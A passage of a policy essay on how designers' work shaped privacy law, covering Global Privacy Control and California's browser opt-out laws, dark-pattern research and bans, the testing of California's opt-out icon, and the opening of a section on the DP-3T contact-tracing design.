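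In *AB 3048 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to requiring the signal in operating systems when no major mobile system had one. To keep phones usable, he wrote, it was best if "design questions are first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators". He didn't claim that engineers couldn't build the setting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that supported the bill, later summarised his objection more broadly, as regulation moving ahead of technical feasibility, in *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025).

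The objection to the phone requirement didn't apply to the browser requirement. Newsom noted in his letter that most browsers already included the option or accepted a plug-in for it. But a California governor can't veto only part of an ordinary bill, so the objection stopped both requirements.

Newsom had a better case on phones. Apps often send data through code supplied by several other companies, and no working signal existed that all of them would recognise. According to Plural Policy's bill summary, the bill postponed the phone requirement until six months after the agency adopted certain regulations. That allowed time for design work, but it also meant regulators would act first, which Newsom objected to. However, Apple and Google had long offered a device-wide setting to limit advertising tracking, so a single privacy choice for a whole phone was not new.

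Asking developers to act first on a design works badly when they profit from its absence. Google makes both Chrome and Android, and gets 77 per cent of its revenue from advertising, according to figures cited in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii, Dao and colleagues, 2025). The Association of National Advertisers, which had opposed the bill, praised Newsom for "addressing the concerns of the advertising community", PPC Land reported. In July 2026, nearly two years after the veto, the Congressional Research Service found no mobile apps other than browsers that had incorporated GPC.

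The next bill, AB 566, left out operating systems. The legislature passed it on 11 September 2025 and Newsom signed it on 8 October. From 1 January 2027, every browser must have a setting that sends an opt-out signal and that a reasonable person can easily find, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) confirms that this includes browsers on phones. Newsom probably signed because the bill dropped the requirement for phone operating systems, which was all his veto letter had criticised. The mandate covers only browsers, where several companies had already shown a working version, and no company had shown one for a phone operating system.

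### How many websites comply

In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 11,708 websites that they judged popular enough for the CCPA to cover. An automated browser visited each site in December 2023 and in February and April 2024. The researchers first looked for advertising and similar services that were likely to buy or collect personal data. They then sent a GPC signal and checked up to four "privacy strings", which are standard records of a visitor's choice that a site can publish or pass to its advertising partners. They counted a site as compliant if every string it used showed an opt-out.

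The share of compliant sites was 44 per cent in December (1,411 of 3,226), 43 per cent in February and 45 per cent in April (1,620 of 3,566). An earlier study found 12 per cent in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. The earlier study selected its sites differently, so the gap is not reliable evidence that compliance rose or that enforcement had an effect.

The 45 per cent also excludes most of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, because only about a third of these used any of the four strings. A string shows that the site recorded an opt-out, but doesn't show whether its partners stopped using the data. Hausladen and colleagues describe their results as "widespread disregard" for the right to opt out, even though Zimmeck, a co-author, helped to design GPC and edits its specification, which might give a researcher a reason to report high compliance.

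Rasaii and colleagues measured cookies instead. Using a server in the EU, they accepted the cookie banners on thousands of websites and then visited 5,121 others. Before responding to any banner on the second group of sites, they counted the tracking cookies from the first group that the browser sent to trackers. They found 127,645 of these cookies, which they called "intractable", or about 25 per site. Turning GPC on cut the number by about 30 per cent, to roughly 17 per site. Rejecting the banner and returning to the site cut the remainder by another 32 per cent, to about 12.

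The test does not show whether sites complied with the CCPA, because the server was in Europe, where websites have no clear duty to honour GPC. The researchers visited each site only once per run, and ran the GPC test in August 2024, after the July baseline, so ordinary changes to the sites may account for some of the difference. If GPC caused most of the 30 per cent difference, one possible reason is that some companies use the same software for visitors everywhere.

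In March 2026 the company webXray visited 7,634 popular sites from a residential address in California, and 55 per cent set advertising cookies despite the signal, PPC Land reports. An advertising cookie does not prove an illegal sale, and webXray markets its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out. Still, this audit and the Hausladen study used different methods, and both found that more than half the sites they assessed failed.

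### Timing, legal force or politics

Timing explains some of the difference between the two signals. Federal interest in DNT peaked in 2010 and 2011, when the FTC called for it and Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill to require it. W3C did not substantially complete the specification until 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), and Congress never passed the bill. California did pass a law in 2013, when every major browser had the setting, but it required only disclosure. Legislators could hardly have required websites to obey a signal when the group writing the specification couldn't agree on what obeying meant.

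Legal force explains more of the difference in adoption. A website in California can receive both signals today, from the same kinds of browser and in the same political setting, but the law requires it to honour only GPC. Fewer than ten websites had adopted GPC in February 2021, just after Becerra's endorsement. By August 2026, more than 385,000 declared support for it, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a technical review of the signal. Declaring support doesn't prove compliance, but DNT never attracted similar declared support. Testing both signals on the same sites would show more precisely how much the legal duty adds.

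A legal right to object did not by itself make websites honor DNT. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets people use automated means to object to some uses of their data. At the time, all the major browsers could send DNT, and the W3C group had extended its work to consider European consent rules. The group closed eight months later, and no regulator had by then made websites treat DNT as an objection. PPC Land reports that a Berlin court accepted DNT as an objection in an August 2023 case against LinkedIn, but only barred the company from making a misleading statement about DNT. In California, by contrast, the attorney general publicly confirmed within months of GPC's launch that the signal counted as an opt-out.

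That decision resulted from California's politics. DNT's designers had needed advertisers to agree, and advertisers stood to lose money. GPC's designers started with supporters and took their definitions from a statute, so advertisers couldn't block the signal by leaving a working group. Some of the designers also worked in government. Soltani became the first executive director of California's privacy agency, and Soghoian, who had helped to build the DNT prototype, now advises Wyden. Both fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, who stay with a proposal until they find a chance to use it.

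GPC's close fit with California law may make it less useful elsewhere. W3C's reviewers approved the design in October 2026 "with concerns". They thought its reliance on US legal terms had helped adoption, but that this reliance and the lack of any way to extend the signal might limit its use in other countries. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give machine-readable privacy signals legal force under the GDPR. The Council dropped that provision from its position in June 2026, so supporters now depend on the European Parliament to restore it.

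## Dark patterns: a design concept that waited years for law

Global Privacy Control lets people bypass a website's opt-out page. People who still use the page depend on how the company has designed it, and the company may lose money each time someone opts out. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that benefit a company by steering people into choices they would not otherwise make. In this case, designers gave policymakers a name and a classification, but not a working system.

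*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of shopping sites, gives two examples. JustFab, a fashion retailer, showed shoppers an offer with a 60-minute countdown timer, but the offer was still valid after the timer ran out. Other shops promised a discount in exchange for an email address and labelled the refusal button "No thanks, I like paying full price".

The timer misleads customers, which was unlawful long before anyone talked about dark patterns. Ordinary law on deception hardly covers the button, which only makes customers feel foolish for refusing, without deceiving them.

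### From a blog post to a classification

Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark patterns" in July 2010. In his blog post *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), he distinguished dark patterns, which are made carefully and with a good understanding of psychology, from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes. In August he opened darkpatterns.org, a library of examples intended to name and shame the companies responsible, according to List Apart's *Dark Patterns*.

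Brignull's first proposal was a code of ethics that designers could show to pushy bosses, which he called for in a talk reported by Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (September 2010). Unlike a law, bosses could ignore such a code without penalty.

Academic researchers took up the term slowly. In 2018, Gray, Kou and colleagues wrote in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* that the press and working designers had adopted it, while HCI researchers had barely studied it. Two of the researchers spent two months collecting 118 examples that people had shared online, including 45 from social media, 40 from designers' blogs and 19 from news sites.

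The researchers first sorted these into Brignull's eleven types, such as the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. The types overlapped, and some described a kind of content, such as advertising, while others described a general strategy. So the researchers coded the whole collection again and arrived at five categories:

| Category | What the interface does | Example |
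|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Keeps interrupting the user with the same request | Instagram asks the user to turn on notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK" |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | Stamps.com requires a phone call in business hours to close an account |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays relevant information | A newspaper advertises a price of 99 cents, which turns out to last four weeks |
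| Interface interference | Favours some choices over others | An installer greys out an option that still works |
| Forced action | Demands one thing before allowing another | Windows 10 won't shut down until it has installed an update |

The collection can't show how common any of these designs are, because it contains only what people noticed and disliked. The categories also depend on the designer's intent, which the researchers had to infer mostly from screenshots. A regulator who had to prove intent would face the same difficulty.

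### Counting dark patterns on shopping sites

To measure how common the designs were, Mathur and colleagues started from a list of 361,102 popular websites and used software to pick out the English-language shops. An automated browser found product pages on 11,286 of these, then tried to add products to the basket and go to the checkout without paying. It saved about 13 million pieces of text. After removing duplicates, the researchers grouped similar phrases into 10,277 clusters so that a person could check them for suspicious wording.

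"Dark Patterns at Scale", a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, of 15 types, on 1,254 sites (11.1 per cent). The most common were messages about low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313). More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns.

Every four hours for five days, the browser revisited sites with changing messages to find out which messages were false. On 140 sites, 157 timers restarted or expired while the offer continued. Some sites used a random number generator to say how many people were viewing a product. In all, 183 sites had deceptive messages. The researchers also identified 22 companies that supplied shops with notices about other shoppers' activity, two of which advertised that their software could invent orders.

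The method detected only text, so the 11.1 per cent figure would miss most tricks of colour or layout. But it also includes messages that may have been true, such as a warning that three pairs of shoes were left. The study proved deception on 1.6 per cent of all the sites. It measured how often the designs appeared, not how much extra money people spent because of them.

### The DETOUR Act

On 9 April 2019, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, proposed a federal ban on some dark patterns, the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. Their announcement, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2019), noted that the next day was the anniversary of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That scandal had helped California pass the CCPA,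 and it was still useful to legislators a year later.

The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, a 2019 U.S. Senate bill, would have applied only to services with more than 100 million users a month. It would have barred them from designing interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of obscuring, subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice in order to get their consent or data. Because the effect alone was enough, the FTC would not have had to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. The bill would also have required informed consent before a company divided users into groups for behavioural experiments, which might have covered many of the small trials that companies use to choose a design.

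In *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* (2019), Will Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the wording was ambiguous and would let the FTC second-guess every design decision. He had a point, since every interface affects what people choose, even just by putting one button above another. The sponsors responded by leaving the details to FTC rules and a professional standards body, which would define harmless practices such as privacy-protecting defaults. Companies would therefore have had to wait for those rules to learn exactly what the Act prohibited.

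The bill died in committee (LegiScan, *US SB1084*). Congress has not passed it since, although its supporters reintroduced it in December 2021 (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Ban 'Dark Patterns'*, 2021) and again in July 2023 with the same central prohibition (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023).

### California's ban

Californians already had a right to opt out, and by 2020 there was evidence that companies were making it hard to use. Consumer Reports had asked more than 500 Californians to send opt-out requests to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The testers were somewhat or very dissatisfied 52 per cent of the time. According to Consumer Reports (2021), the attorney general relied partly on this study in writing new rules.

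The rules took effect on 15 March 2021, almost eleven years after Brignull's blog post. They banned opt-out methods that were designed to subvert or impair a consumer's choice or that substantially had that effect. A business could not use double negatives, make opting out take more steps than opting in, or make people click through reasons not to opt out. The same package included an optional opt-out icon.

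The amendments that voters had approved in November 2020 went further and put the term "dark pattern" into the statute. A company cannot treat a click obtained through a dark pattern as consent. Later regulations set out five principles, including "symmetry in choice", which requires that the path to the more private option be no longer or more difficult than the path to the less private one. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, in part because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

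### What websites did after the ban

In *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues tested how well large companies followed these rules. They chose 330 popular sites that had an opt-out link and probably fell under the CCPA. In March 2024 a researcher tried to opt out of each one, using an invented California resident's details and a connection that appeared to come from the state. A second researcher judged the screenshots independently, a third settled disagreements, and the team tracked the resulting emails for two months.

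The sites resolved 245 of the 330 requests, or 74 per cent. This figure includes 51 sites that said they had no record of the invented person. The researchers could not submit a request on 37 sites, for reasons such as a broken page or an instruction to telephone. Another 48 sites accepted a request but left it unfinished or never made the outcome clear.

Of the 292 sites where the researchers submitted a request through the site's own process, 200 had at least one dark pattern. The most common was asking people to confirm their identity (71 sites), which the rules prohibit for opt-outs. The second most common was not saying clearly whether the request had worked (62 sites). The rules make it optional to tell people this, so a company can leave them in doubt without clearly breaking the rules. On 56 sites, opting out took nine clicks or more. The rules require "minimal steps" but give no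 number, and the researchers chose nine as the threshold because it was one standard deviation above the average.

Tran and colleagues think compliance has improved, because only 40 per cent of requests in the Consumer Reports study were fully resolved. The comparison is weak because Consumer Reports tested data brokers, whose whole business is selling data, while Tran and colleagues tested well-known shops, banks and other large companies. Without a count of dark patterns on the same sites before 2021, nobody can say how many the ban removed.

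The study also partly supports Rinehart's objection. The two researchers agreed well on about half of the dark patterns they checked, mainly those that depended on a plain fact, such as whether the site asked for a code sent by email. They agreed much less on some patterns involving confusing wording or visual design. If two people using the same questionnaire can't agree on whether a page is confusing, a company and a regulator are unlikely to agree either.

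### Europe's two laws

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to decide freely. It has applied to platforms in general since February 2024. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked a verified account.

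The article covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that fall under the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It does not apply to a shop that sells its own goods on its own website.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to close this gap. Article 10 would apply nearly the same prohibition to every trader with an online interface. An annex would list designs that are always unlawful, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. The practices covered include false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine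 a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The power to update the list responds directly to the pacing problem. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power, having argued for such a mechanism before the proposal. They would extend it to the whole list of banned practices, including those in physical shops. Others may object that the Commission would be deciding what is illegal, even though the EU treaties allow only the legislature to settle the essential elements of a law.

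When the Commission published the proposal, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position. Both have to agree on a text, and traders would then have twelve months to redesign their interfaces.

### Subscriptions, Amazon and expert witnesses

In the United States, the largest dark-pattern case concerned subscriptions. The FTC began work in 2019 on a rule that would have made cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up, and adopted it in October 2024. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions, because the FTC had left out a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires this procedural step for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The judges did not find that requiring easy cancellation was bad or impractical.

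The FTC could still sue under older law. In 2023 it had accused Amazon of using dark patterns to enrol people in Prime, its paid membership, and of making it hard to cancel. Employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which the FTC said could no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

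The main statute in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which Congress passed in December 2010, five months after Brignull's blog post. It doesn't mention dark patterns, but it requires sellers to disclose the terms of a subscription before taking payment details, get informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Under such general wording, a court has to decide whether a particular screen was clear and whether a particular way to cancel was simple. A designer can help by taking the judge through each step and explaining what a typical customer would notice. Brignull now works as an expert witness in lawsuits about subscriptions, cancellation and online manipulation, according to *Dr Harry Brignull*, a page on Deceptive Patterns, the site he founded. The page lists no cases, so his effect on their outcomes is hard to judge.

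### How much of the law came from designers

The same page credits Brignull's site with concepts that appear in the Digital Services Act and California's statute. Yang and colleagues write that Gray's work influenced the DETOUR Act. Neither claim is easy to check because, as Yang and colleagues note, legal texts rarely cite researchers.

The text of the DETOUR Act gives little support to the claim about Gray. It never uses the term "dark pattern", and its test of impaired autonomy doesn't follow Brignull's or Gray's definitions, which are both about tricking or deceiving users. The senators' announcement quoted supporters from Microsoft, Mozilla and several advocacy groups, but none of the researchers behind the taxonomies. According to Graham's *Lawmakers announce support for bill to ban manipulative ‘dark patterns’*, Gray did endorse the bill, but only after it had gained more sponsors.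 The study by Mathur and colleagues came out after the bill and cites the senators' announcement.

The announcement is better evidence for the claim. It uses Brignull's term throughout, and its first example is an interruption that repeats until the user agrees. A year earlier, Gray and colleagues had named this pattern "nagging", which Brignull's list did not include. The senators' staff may have taken the example from that paper, or from a 2018 report by the Norwegian Consumer Council on how Google, Facebook and Microsoft steered people away from private settings.

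California's definition is clearly related to the failed DETOUR bill. In the version Tran and colleagues quote, it covers interfaces that "substantially subvert or impair user autonomy, decision-making, and choice". A later federal privacy bill in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chart 1 Federal Privacy Bills* (2023) repeats the DETOUR wording almost exactly. So a bill that never left committee supplied language for a state law, and as far as the record shows, that language came from legislators' offices.

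| Legal text | Does it use the term? | Would it probably exist without the designers' work? |
|---|---|---|
| General US and EU bans on deceiving consumers | No | Yes, both are older than the term |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (2010) | No | Yes, it followed a Senate inquiry into hidden subscription charges |
| DETOUR bill (2019) | Only in its sponsors' publicity | Perhaps, as a narrower bill about consent |
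| California's 2021 opt-out rules | Only in publicity about them | Probably, since the Consumer Reports tests had shown the problem |
| California's statutory definition (2020) | Yes | Probably not in this form |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (2022) | Only in the preamble | Less likely as a general ban |

Mathur and colleagues considered the false timers and invented orders in their study already plainly unlawful in the United States and the EU. Designers had more influence on the law covering interfaces that pressure people without lying to them. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission issue guidance on three practices: making some choices more prominent, asking again after the user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These match interface interference, nagging and obstruction in the 2018 classification. Legislators could have learned of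 each practice from ordinary complaints, but without the classification they would have had less reason to treat a repeated pop-up and a hidden cancellation page as the same kind of wrong.

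## California's opt-out icon: testing a design during rulemaking

Designers' influence on the law is easier to trace for California's opt-out icon, because the researchers and the regulator both left dated documents. The icon is a small blue oval, with a tick on one side and a cross on the other, that sits beside a website's "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. Researchers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan, designed and tested it while the state was still writing its privacy rules. When the attorney general proposed an altered version, they tested that too and found that about a quarter of participants thought clicking it would allow the site to sell their data.

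The CCPA created the opportunity. It required the attorney general to establish a recognisable, uniform opt-out logo or button, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *CCPA Regulations Update and the Opt-Out Icon Has Arrived*. The researchers therefore knew what the state needed and who would choose it, and each new draft of the regulations had a deadline for comments.

| Date | What happened |
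|---|---|
| 11 October 2019 | The attorney general publishes draft rules that allow a button but don't show one |
| 4 February 2020 | The researchers recommend a blue icon that resembles a toggle switch |
| 10 February 2020 | The attorney general proposes a red toggle with a different design |
| 24 February 2020 | The researchers report that the red toggle misleads people |
| 11 March 2020 | The attorney general removes the icon from the draft |
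| 28 May 2020 | The researchers report on four more icons, at the attorney general's request, and advise against all of them |
| 14 August 2020 | The first CCPA rules take effect without an icon |
| 10 December 2020 | The attorney general proposes the researchers' blue icon |
| 15 March 2021 | The rule containing the blue icon takes effect |

Some documents date the red toggle to 7 February. The attorney general released a revised text that day and changed it again three days later, according to Davis Polk's *Unofficial Markup of Proposed CCPA Regulations* (2020).

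### Choosing the icons

*Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the early studies in full. The researchers first asked colleagues to sketch three ideas on sticky notes: having a choice, opting out, and stopping a sale of personal information. They avoided drawing privacy itself because it means different things to different people, and locks and shields already stood for security. They grouped the sketches by theme and dropped any that would be unreadable at the size of a web icon. Three graphic designers then drew variations, and the researchers picked 11. They added a green icon promoted for the same purpose by the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry body that had walked out of the Do Not Track talks.

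In the first test, 240 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each saw one of the 12 icons. Half saw it alone and half saw it beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". They described what the icon meant to them and what they expected to happen if they clicked it. Then they looked at all 12 and chose the best one for each purpose.

For "do not sell", 39 per cent chose a dollar sign with a slash through it, far more than chose any other icon. But in a second test, with 280 new participants and five icons, people who saw the slashed dollar without text rarely understood it. Twelve thought it meant that something was free, six thought it meant that a shop didn't take cash, and only one thought it meant that selling was not allowed. Most people who saw the blue toggle alone said it had something to do with accepting or declining, or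 turning something on or off. If the researchers had asked only which icon people liked, they would probably have recommended one that people misread.

The second test also gave reason to doubt that people will learn any icon they see often enough. Advertisers had used another Digital Advertising Alliance icon, AdChoices, since 2010, but only 40 of the 280 participants remembered seeing it, and six expected it to lead to choices about advertising.

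### Choosing the words

The researchers next tested 16 phrases without icons on 540 people. Short phrases such as "Do Not Sell" failed because people didn't know what was for sale. Of 45 people who saw a phrase that mentioned selling but not information, 18 thought it referred to a physical product.

Of the people who saw "Privacy Options", 68 per cent expected some kind of choice, but none of them mentioned the sale of data. The phrases in the draft rules, "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" and "Do Not Sell My Info", were better at conveying a choice about the sale of data but worse at suggesting any other privacy setting.

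### Testing icons and words together

The main experiment combined three icons (the toggle, the slashed dollar and the advertising industry's green icon) with five phrases. It also tested each icon and each phrase alone, for a total of 23 versions. The researchers showed each of 1,468 people one version, so about 64 people saw each. The version appeared at the bottom of a fictional shoe shop's page, inside an orange box so participants would notice it. Participants wrote what they thought a click would do, then rated how likely each of eight outcomes was.

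The toggle with "Privacy Options" best conveyed general privacy choices. Of the people who saw it, 93 per cent thought it would definitely or probably lead to choices about how the site used and shared their information. But "Privacy Options" did almost as well with the other icons or with no icon, so the result was mostly due to the words.

Text without an icon best conveyed that people had choices about the sale of their data. Eighty-two per cent of people who saw only "Do Not Sell My Info" expected such choices, compared with 68 per cent of those who saw only "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The slashed dollar icon made some people think of payment even when it appeared with text, and "Personal Info Choices" led some to expect a form asking for details such as their shoe size.

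The toggle caused a more serious problem when it appeared next to "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Forty per cent of people who saw this pair thought that clicking would definitely or probably give the site permission to sell their data. The odds of this mistake (the number of people who made it divided by the number who didn't) were about five times as high as for the same words without an icon. It is unclear how common the mistake would be on a real site, because it didn't emerge as a pattern when people answered in their own words, and the question itself may have suggested it.

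On 4 February 2020, Cranor, Habib and colleagues recommended the toggle to the attorney general in *Design and Evaluation of a Usable Icon and Tagline* (2020), with either "Privacy Options" or the wording in the draft rules. They wrote in their summary that the toggle had not led to any particularly problematic misconceptions, which was too reassuring given the 40 per cent. The attorney general also could not simply adopt the best pairing of icon and tagline, because the legislature had written "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" into the Act in 2018, before anyone had tested it with an icon.

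### The attorney general's toggle

The researchers had designed their icon to suggest a switch without looking like a working one. It had a tick and a cross with a slanted line between them, on a blue background because blue doesn't usually mean on or off. The attorney general's version was red, replaced the tick with a plain circle, and removed the slanted line. It looked very much like the switches in an iPhone's settings.

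This matters because the icon was meant to link to a page where people could opt out, whereas a switch changes a setting at once. Someone who took the red icon for a switch also had to guess its position. Red might mean that "Do Not Sell" was off, so the site was selling their data, or that selling was forbidden. People who believed selling was already forbidden would have a good reason not to click the icon. One participant thought that if a user turned it on, "they will be free to sell your personal information".

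Users on Twitter quickly raised the same worry. To check it, the researchers compared their own toggle, the attorney general's, and a copy of the attorney general's with a larger cross. They made each design in red and in blue, and showed each participant one of the six versions beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" on the shoe shop's page. They recruited 421 people and excluded 23 who gave nonsensical answers. Cranor, Habib and colleagues (2020) reported the results on 24 February in *User Testing of the Proposed CCPA Do-Not-Sell Icon*.

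The table gives the counts that Habib and colleagues published the next year, with the two colours combined.

| What people said a click would do | Researchers' toggle | Attorney general's toggle | Attorney general's toggle, larger cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a page with choices about the sale of data | 21.2% | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| Allow the site to sell their data | 7.3% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| Stop the site from selling their data | 6.6% | 6.0% | 9.1% |

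The mistake in the second row is the harmful one because it would discourage people from opting out. People who make the mistake in the third row will still click and reach the right page.

Colour mattered much less than shape. The red version of the researchers' toggle was better than the blue one at conveying a choice about selling, but people were also more likely to mistake it for a switch that would stop the sale. The researchers recommended blue because they considered that confusion the greater risk.

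These results call for caution because the researchers were comparing their own design with a rival, and because somebody had to judge which category each written answer belonged in. In the February report, only 4 per cent of people who saw either of the attorney general's designs expected a page of choices, whereas the counts in the 2021 paper come to about 10 per cent. The rating questions, which needed no such judgement, also favoured the researchers' toggle, but by less. The odds of a mistake about whether a click would allow the sale were 1.8 times as high with the attorney general's red toggle. So the red toggle was worse, though perhaps not by as much as the written answers suggest.

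### How the researchers replied in two weeks

The public could comment on the new draft from 10 to 25 February, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The researchers sent their report a day before the deadline.

They could do this because they already had the shoe shop page, a questionnaire that needed only small changes, and a system for sorting the answers. Lorrie Cranor, the computer scientist whose group at Carnegie Mellon worked on the icon, also credits the team's range of expertise, flexible research funding, and cheap, fast online recruitment in *Informing California Privacy Regulations with Evidence from Research*, published in Communications of the ACM. The 421 participants each received $1 for a task that took under five minutes, for a total of $421 before the platform's fees and the researchers' salaries.

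They also asked only whether one drawing misled more people than another, so they could keep everything else on the page the same. A study of whether opt-out links protect people's privacy would have taken far longer, and the attorney general had not asked for one.

The participants, recruited online, were younger, better educated and more familiar with technology than Americans in general, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. Cranor argues that such samples are still useful for comparing alternatives, which is reasonable here because the researchers assigned people to the designs at random. But they didn't test the icons with screen readers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the designs work for blind people.

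### Removal, four more icons and adoption

The attorney general removed the icon on 11 March. The researchers later wrote that this was in response to their findings, and the dates fit, but other people had objected too. In a comment, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2020) doubted that any logo was worth adding and preferred a broader redesign of privacy notices, but supported the researchers' tested design if the state insisted on having a logo.

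The attorney general's office then asked the researchers to test four icons it had chosen, and it paid the participants. All four used a dollar sign, and three closely resembled icons that people had misread in the earlier studies. This time the office also wanted to know whether people would notice an icon and want to click it.

*CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing* (Cranor, Habib and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 1,002 Californians. The researchers asked them to find a link about overnight delivery on a shop's web page, two lines above the opt-out link, to draw their eyes to the right part of the page without mentioning privacy. They then hid the page and asked whether it had offered any way to stop the shop from selling personal information. Of those shown the opt-out link without an icon, 31 per cent remembered it. A price-tag icon raised this to 52 per cent and a stop sign to 43 per cent,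 while the other two icons made no statistically significant difference.

The icons didn't help people understand the link. When the link had no icon, 64 per cent of people correctly described what it would do, compared with 56 to 59 per cent when it had one. The icons also didn't make people significantly more likely to say they would click. The researchers advised the state to use the words alone or to test other icons. They suggested reconsidering the blue toggle, but said it needed more testing to see whether people would notice it and want to click.

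The attorney general proposed the blue toggle in December without any published test of that kind. The office's notice, in *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2021), listed five documents that it had relied on and was adding to the rulemaking file. One was the May report. Two others, with Hana Habib as lead author, were about how hard it is to find and use websites' privacy choices. The list is much firmer evidence that research influenced policy than exists for most of the dark-pattern laws, although the May report had not tested the icon that the state adopted.

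The exchange took just over 13 months from the first report to the final rule. The researchers twice put other work aside to answer the attorney general, then waited more than six months for the December decision. A team that had left the project after May would have had no part in any further changes.

### What the icon requires and whether it works

ESPC's *Approval of Additional CCPA Regulations* (2021), a copy of the state's notice, describes "a uniform icon required by the CCPA". The Act required the attorney general to provide an icon, but the 2021 rule did not require businesses to use it. A business could add the icon beside the opt-out link, at about the same size as its other buttons, but could not replace the link with it. The researchers had also asked the state to specify where on a page the opt-out must appear, but the rule did not.

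Regulations that took effect in March 2023 let a business replace its separate privacy links with a single one called "Your Privacy Choices" or "Your California Privacy Choices", but require it to show the icon if it does. The researchers had argued for a similar approach, with one standard route to all of a site's privacy settings, and "Privacy Choices" had come a close second in their tests.

It is not clear how many sites show the icon. *CCPA's Third Amended Regulations* (April 2021), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, predicted that few would, but the icon was entirely optional then, and the 2023 rules have since given businesses a reason to adopt it.

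The studies also don't show that the icon leads more people to opt out. Participants looked at a picture of a website and said what they expected or intended to do. In the May study, between 58 and 66 per cent said they would definitely or probably click, often out of curiosity, but the researchers had just pointed out the link, which people busy shopping might not notice.

People who click the icon still have to complete the company's opt-out process. Consumer Reports told the attorney general in October 2020 that this sometimes meant downloading other companies' software. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that an icon leaves most of the work to the user, and say that automatic tools, such as browser signals, would reduce that work more. A large website could measure the icon's effect by showing it to half its visitors and comparing how many in each half opt out. But a company that makes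 money from selling data has little reason to run that test, and even less reason to publish the results.

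## Contact-tracing apps in 2020: a design that shaped policy within weeks

In 2020 a design for contact-tracing apps shaped policy within weeks, whereas California took 13 months to settle on an icon. A group of mostly European researchers published the design on 3 April, and by 26 April the German government had dropped its own plan in favour of the same approach. On 19 June, eleven weeks after publication, the Swiss parliament wrote the design's main features into law.

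Contact tracing means finding and warning the people a patient may have infected. Health workers usually do this by interviewing the patient. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, who created the design, gave two reasons in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020) why interviews would not be enough for Covid-19. Interviewers could not keep up with the number of cases, and patients could not name strangers who had sat near them on a train. An app could warn those strangers automatically. Speed mattered too, because people who did not yet have symptoms caused about half of all infections.

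### How a phone records a contact

Each phone with the app repeatedly broadcasts a random-looking number over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio that uses little power. It also stores the numbers it receives from other phones, along with the strength of each signal, which roughly indicates distance. If a phone always sent the same number, a shop or the police could track its owner, so the phone changes the number every few minutes. A phone that changes its number every 15 minutes uses 96 numbers a day.

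The researchers called their system Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing, or DP-3T. In its simplest version, the phone starts with a secret random seed and calculates a new one each day:

SK(*t*) = H(SK(*t* − 1))

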